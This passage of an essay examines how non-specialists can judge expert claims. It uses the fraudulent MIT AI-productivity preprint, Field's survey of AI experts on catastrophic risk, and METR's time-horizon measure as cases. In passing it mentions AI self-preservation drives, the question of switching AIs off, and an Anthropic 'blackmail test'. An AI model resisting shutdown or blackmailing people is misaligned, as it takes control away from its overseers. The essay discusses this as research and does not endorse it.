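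Two eminent MIT economists praised the work in Lahart (2024), *New Study Shows AI Made Some Workers More Productive*. Daron Acemoglu, who had just won a Nobel Prize, called it "fantastic", and David Autor said he was "floored". Neither had any obvious reason to flatter it, because the results were inconvenient for both. Acemoglu doubts that AI will do much for productivity, and Autor hopes that it will reduce inequality.

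Dugan and Lahart report in *An MIT Student Awed Top Economists With His AI Study* that the doubts came from someone outside economics, Charles Elkan, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, who had led machine-learning teams at Amazon. The technology seemed too good for the date the company had supposedly introduced it. Elkan could think of only two American materials companies with that many scientists, 3M and Corning, and wondered why either would keep quiet about such a success. On 5 January 2025 he wrote to Acemoglu and Autor to question the paper's integrity.

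The two professors began to investigate. At the end of January, Corning complained to a United Nations agency about the web address corningresearch.com, which the agency found Toner-Rodgers had apparently registered. In February the professors took the case to MIT's disciplinary committee. Corning and 3M have said that they neither ran the experiment nor shared any data with him. Dugan and Lahart compared two earlier drafts and found that the number of research teams had dropped from 421 to 221 between April and September 2024. They write that he appears to have invented the whole study. Toner-Rodgers told fellow students that the data were real, but that he had forged an agreement to use them after the company tried to withdraw.

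MIT publicly disowned the paper on 16 May. In *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025), it said that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data", and that it was making the statement partly because the paper had become so prominent.

For more than four months, a few people in Massachusetts had known of serious doubts that no reader could have found in print, which illustrates Collins's point about what papers leave out. On 10 January, five days after Elkan's email, Daniel (2025), in *Will AI help or hurt workers?*, was still telling visitors to an MIT website that both professors had "raved about" the research. Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct* notes that the European Central Bank and the Congressional Research Service, which briefs the US Congress, both referred to the preprint. The Congressional Research Service report it lists is dated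 27 March, weeks after MIT's investigation began.

The case is much worse for his remedy. An outsider who followed the specialists in December 2024 would have understood their view correctly and therefore believed the paper. Contact among the specialists was part of the problem. Toner-Rodgers had presented his work at a lunchtime seminar with Acemoglu in the room, and Dugan and Lahart describe a department whose members took one another's honesty for granted. Similar trust led the Glasgow physicists to believe their Russian visitor about sapphire, to their benefit.

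The economists knew economics well, but many of the warning signs concerned materials science. *AI, Materials, and Fraud, Oh My!*, a blog post by a writer with a background in that field, lists several. Few companies do so much research on materials as different as metal alloys and biological materials. The paper used a single measure of novelty for all of them, although what makes an alloy new is quite different from what makes a polymer new. Nearly every result was clean and significant. The writer published this list on the day MIT made its statement, and concedes that hindsight helps. The writer had seen the press coverage months earlier but had not opened the preprint, because it seemed natural that AI would make researchers more productive.

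Specialists can also make the opposite mistake and miss an unknown Einstein, as some of the physicists who declined to read Clapham's paper knew. Nobody can say how often this happens, because a correct paper that everyone ignores doesn't get the scrutiny that someone like Elkan will probably give a famous fraudulent one sooner or later.

### When the specialists disagree

Collins advises citizens and policymakers to follow the expert community on strictly technical questions, but experts don't share a view on the dangers of AI. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) collects their estimates of the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe. It lists Yann LeCun at zero, Geoffrey Hinton and the safety researcher Paul Christiano at about 50 per cent, and Eliezer Yudkowsky and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy at close to 100. Sources also differ on Hinton's estimate, which The Guardian gave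 as 10 to 20 per cent.

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, suspected that many AI experts had never come across the basic ideas of AI safety research. He surveyed 111 people, mostly academics in machine learning, and asked how well they knew four of its terms:

- the alignment problem: how to make AI systems reliably pursue human values and interests;
- scalable oversight: how people can keep control of systems more capable than they are;
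- instrumental convergence: the tendency of intelligent agents to pursue certain subgoals, such as staying in operation, whatever their final goals;
- coherent extrapolated volition: the proposal that AI should do what people would want if they were wiser and better informed.

| Term | Never heard of it, or only heard of it | Know it well or fairly well |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment problem | 33% | 47% |
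| Scalable oversight | 58% | 23% |
| Instrumental convergence | 63% | 21% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | 77% | 8% |

The abstract wrongly says that only 21 per cent of the experts "had heard of" instrumental convergence. That figure is the share who knew it at least fairly well. A reader who stopped at the abstract would repeat the mistake.

Field found two clusters of opinion. Some experts see AI as a tool that people can control and, if necessary, switch off. Others expect it to become an agent with drives of its own. The first group knew less about safety research, and Field suggests that their scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from real disagreement. Among people who knew about scalable oversight, 15 per cent agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41 per cent of the rest.

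I find the suggestion plausible but the evidence thin. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated was 0.23, which means that one accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variation in the other (0.23 squared). The cause could also run the other way, because people who worry about AI have more reason to learn the vocabulary. Some respondents may also have known an idea without knowing its name. About half of all respondents agreed that sufficiently advanced AI will develop a drive to preserve itself, although most didn't know the term for it.

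The sample is another problem. Field wrote to 1,090 people and about one in ten replied. Most of the safety researchers came from a Cambridge fellowship programme that also paid for the survey. Every average he reports for safety researchers is a whole number of sevenths (1.57 is 11/7, and 4.71 is 33/7), which strongly suggests that only seven of them answered those questions. The survey also dates from early 2025 at the latest, and AI has changed enough since then that some respondents have probably changed their minds.

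The safety researchers, in turn, knew less than the others about some standard ideas in machine learning. A reader who wants to learn what "the specialists" think therefore has to decide which specialists she means, because the two groups disagree. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), the safety researchers gave an average of 1.57 to the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated. Academics averaged 3.27 and people in industry 3.57.

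Both groups also have something to gain. Companies that sell AI want customers and governments to think the risks are manageable, and a safety researcher's job depends on the risks being serious. Collins considers it part of expertise to distinguish scientists who care about the truth from those whom tobacco and oil companies pay for convenient results. This is harder in AI because some of the people who know most about the newest models work for the companies that make them, and a reader who ignored them all would lose much of the best evidence.

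People who join a group probably pick up its biases. Collins writes of the gravitational-wave physicists that he "got to like them and like their project". This did little harm, since hardly any qualified person thought the project misguided. Someone who spent as many years among AI safety researchers, or at an AI company, might come to like those projects just as much. Field's survey can't show how much of the difference between the groups comes from membership, because people choose which group to join.

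A conscientious reader could try to join both, but immersion takes a lot of work and the knowledge it gives goes out of date. When Collins went through the emails physicists sent in the first days after LIGO's detectors picked up their first gravitational wave, in September 2015, he found 45 senders and roughly knew who 20 of them were. He thought he would have known about 40 a few years earlier. In the same year he marked an answer wrong because the field's view of one kind of noise had changed while he was away. AI changes faster than gravitational-wave physics, so an outsider's knowledge of it would go out of date sooner.

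Collins borrows another suggestion for deciding policy from the philosopher John Rawls. Everyone in a dispute would imagine having to choose a policy without knowing which side they would be on. He thinks even Clapham would then agree that a paper ten specialists had declined to study was not a good enough reason to redesign LIGO. The method works there because one side is so small. But in Field's survey, 43 per cent agreed that catastrophic risks from AI are generally overstated, so someone who might be on either side could not simply dismiss the other.

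She might still notice something they share. In the same survey, 77 per cent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and only 17 per cent agreed that safety work often slows progress and wastes time. This consensus is vague, and it doesn't settle how fast anyone should build AI. Researchers agree less as the questions become more specific. Before they had talked, the researchers in *TASTE* agreed about individual safety proposals barely more often than they would have by chance.

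This weakens Collins's advice more than his argument about reading. Somebody who has read only a few alarming papers, or only LeCun, would get a better idea of what AI experts think by spending a month with them, but she wouldn't learn who was right.

### Judging without joining

Most readers will never join any of these groups, but they could still learn some of the specialists' criteria, as Collins suggests. In AI, this would have helped with Lawsen's joke paper, because anyone who looked up its first author would have found a chatbot. But someone who had learned to check the obvious signs of quality would have trusted Toner-Rodgers more, because all of them were in his favor. He was at a famous university, had been praised by a Nobel laureate and had submitted his paper to a leading journal.

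The best evidence that a little expert help improves outsiders' judgement comes from Hoogeveen and colleagues. Their participants' accuracy rose from 59 to 67 per cent when they learned how strong the original evidence was. That is again about two more correct answers out of 27, a good improvement for a small addition to a short description. However, the study concerned social science, and a note about credibility might not work equally well in AI.

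Field tried something similar on his experts, with much less effect. He had each of them read one of four passages, including an explanation of the alignment problem by Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, and a magazine article that did not mention catastrophe. Opinions shifted slightly towards concern, but not by enough to rule out chance. One short passage is a weak test of how much reading can change opinions, and these readers already had opinions to defend.

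Researchers can also say outright what a number does not mean. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, publishes a "time horizon" for each one. This is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person takes. METR warns in its notes on the measure that a two-hour horizon does not mean the model can work on its own for two hours. The model may need only minutes for a task that takes a person two hours. The tasks are mostly software work with results that can be checked, so the figure does not carry over to a whole job. Because the model fails half the time at that length, anyone who needs it to be reliable has to give it much shorter tasks.

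A note like this can prevent a reading error if people see it. Notes did little for people who learned about *AI 2027* or the blackmail test through headlines, but Willison opened Anthropic's study and interpreted it correctly.

Correcting credibility errors takes a different sort of document, one that reports what specialists think of each other's claims. The International AI Safety Report is meant to do this. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in AI, leads the large group of experts who write it, with advice from a panel of government nominees. The first edition (January 2025) says that some experts find it implausible that people could lose control of AI, some think it likely, and others give it a modest likelihood but think it deserves attention because it would be so severe. A reader can learn from this passage that the field is divided, which she could not have learned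 from any single paper on either side, but not how many experts hold each view. Studies of whether such reports improve readers' judgement are hard to find.

*AI, Materials, and Fraud, Oh My!* proposes an easier improvement, which is to let people comment on arXiv preprints. A materials scientist who doubted Toner-Rodgers's measure of novelty could then have said so where economists would see it. One materials researcher, Robert Palgrave, was sceptical when Toner-Rodgers's paper first came out. Readers would still have to scroll down to the comments, as they do on forums that already have them.

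Readers can use Elkan's approach without any new system. He asked who else should know if the claim were true, and whether they had said anything. A company whose scientists had suddenly become 44 per cent more productive would surely boast about it, and none had. Most readers could not have named the likely companies, but they could have asked someone who worked for one.

The Cumbrian farmers did much the same. The ministry had told them that there was no significant contamination on the hills before Chernobyl, so they asked to see the earlier measurements. Wynne reports that the ministry first referred them to a document that contained only later data, and then to figures from the lowland coast. Some farmers took this as proof of a cover-up, but they were wrong, because according to Nisbet nobody had ever taken measurements on the hills. Asking was still useful, because it showed that the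 ministry had no hill measurements to support its assurance, and the farmers did not need to understand caesium to see that.
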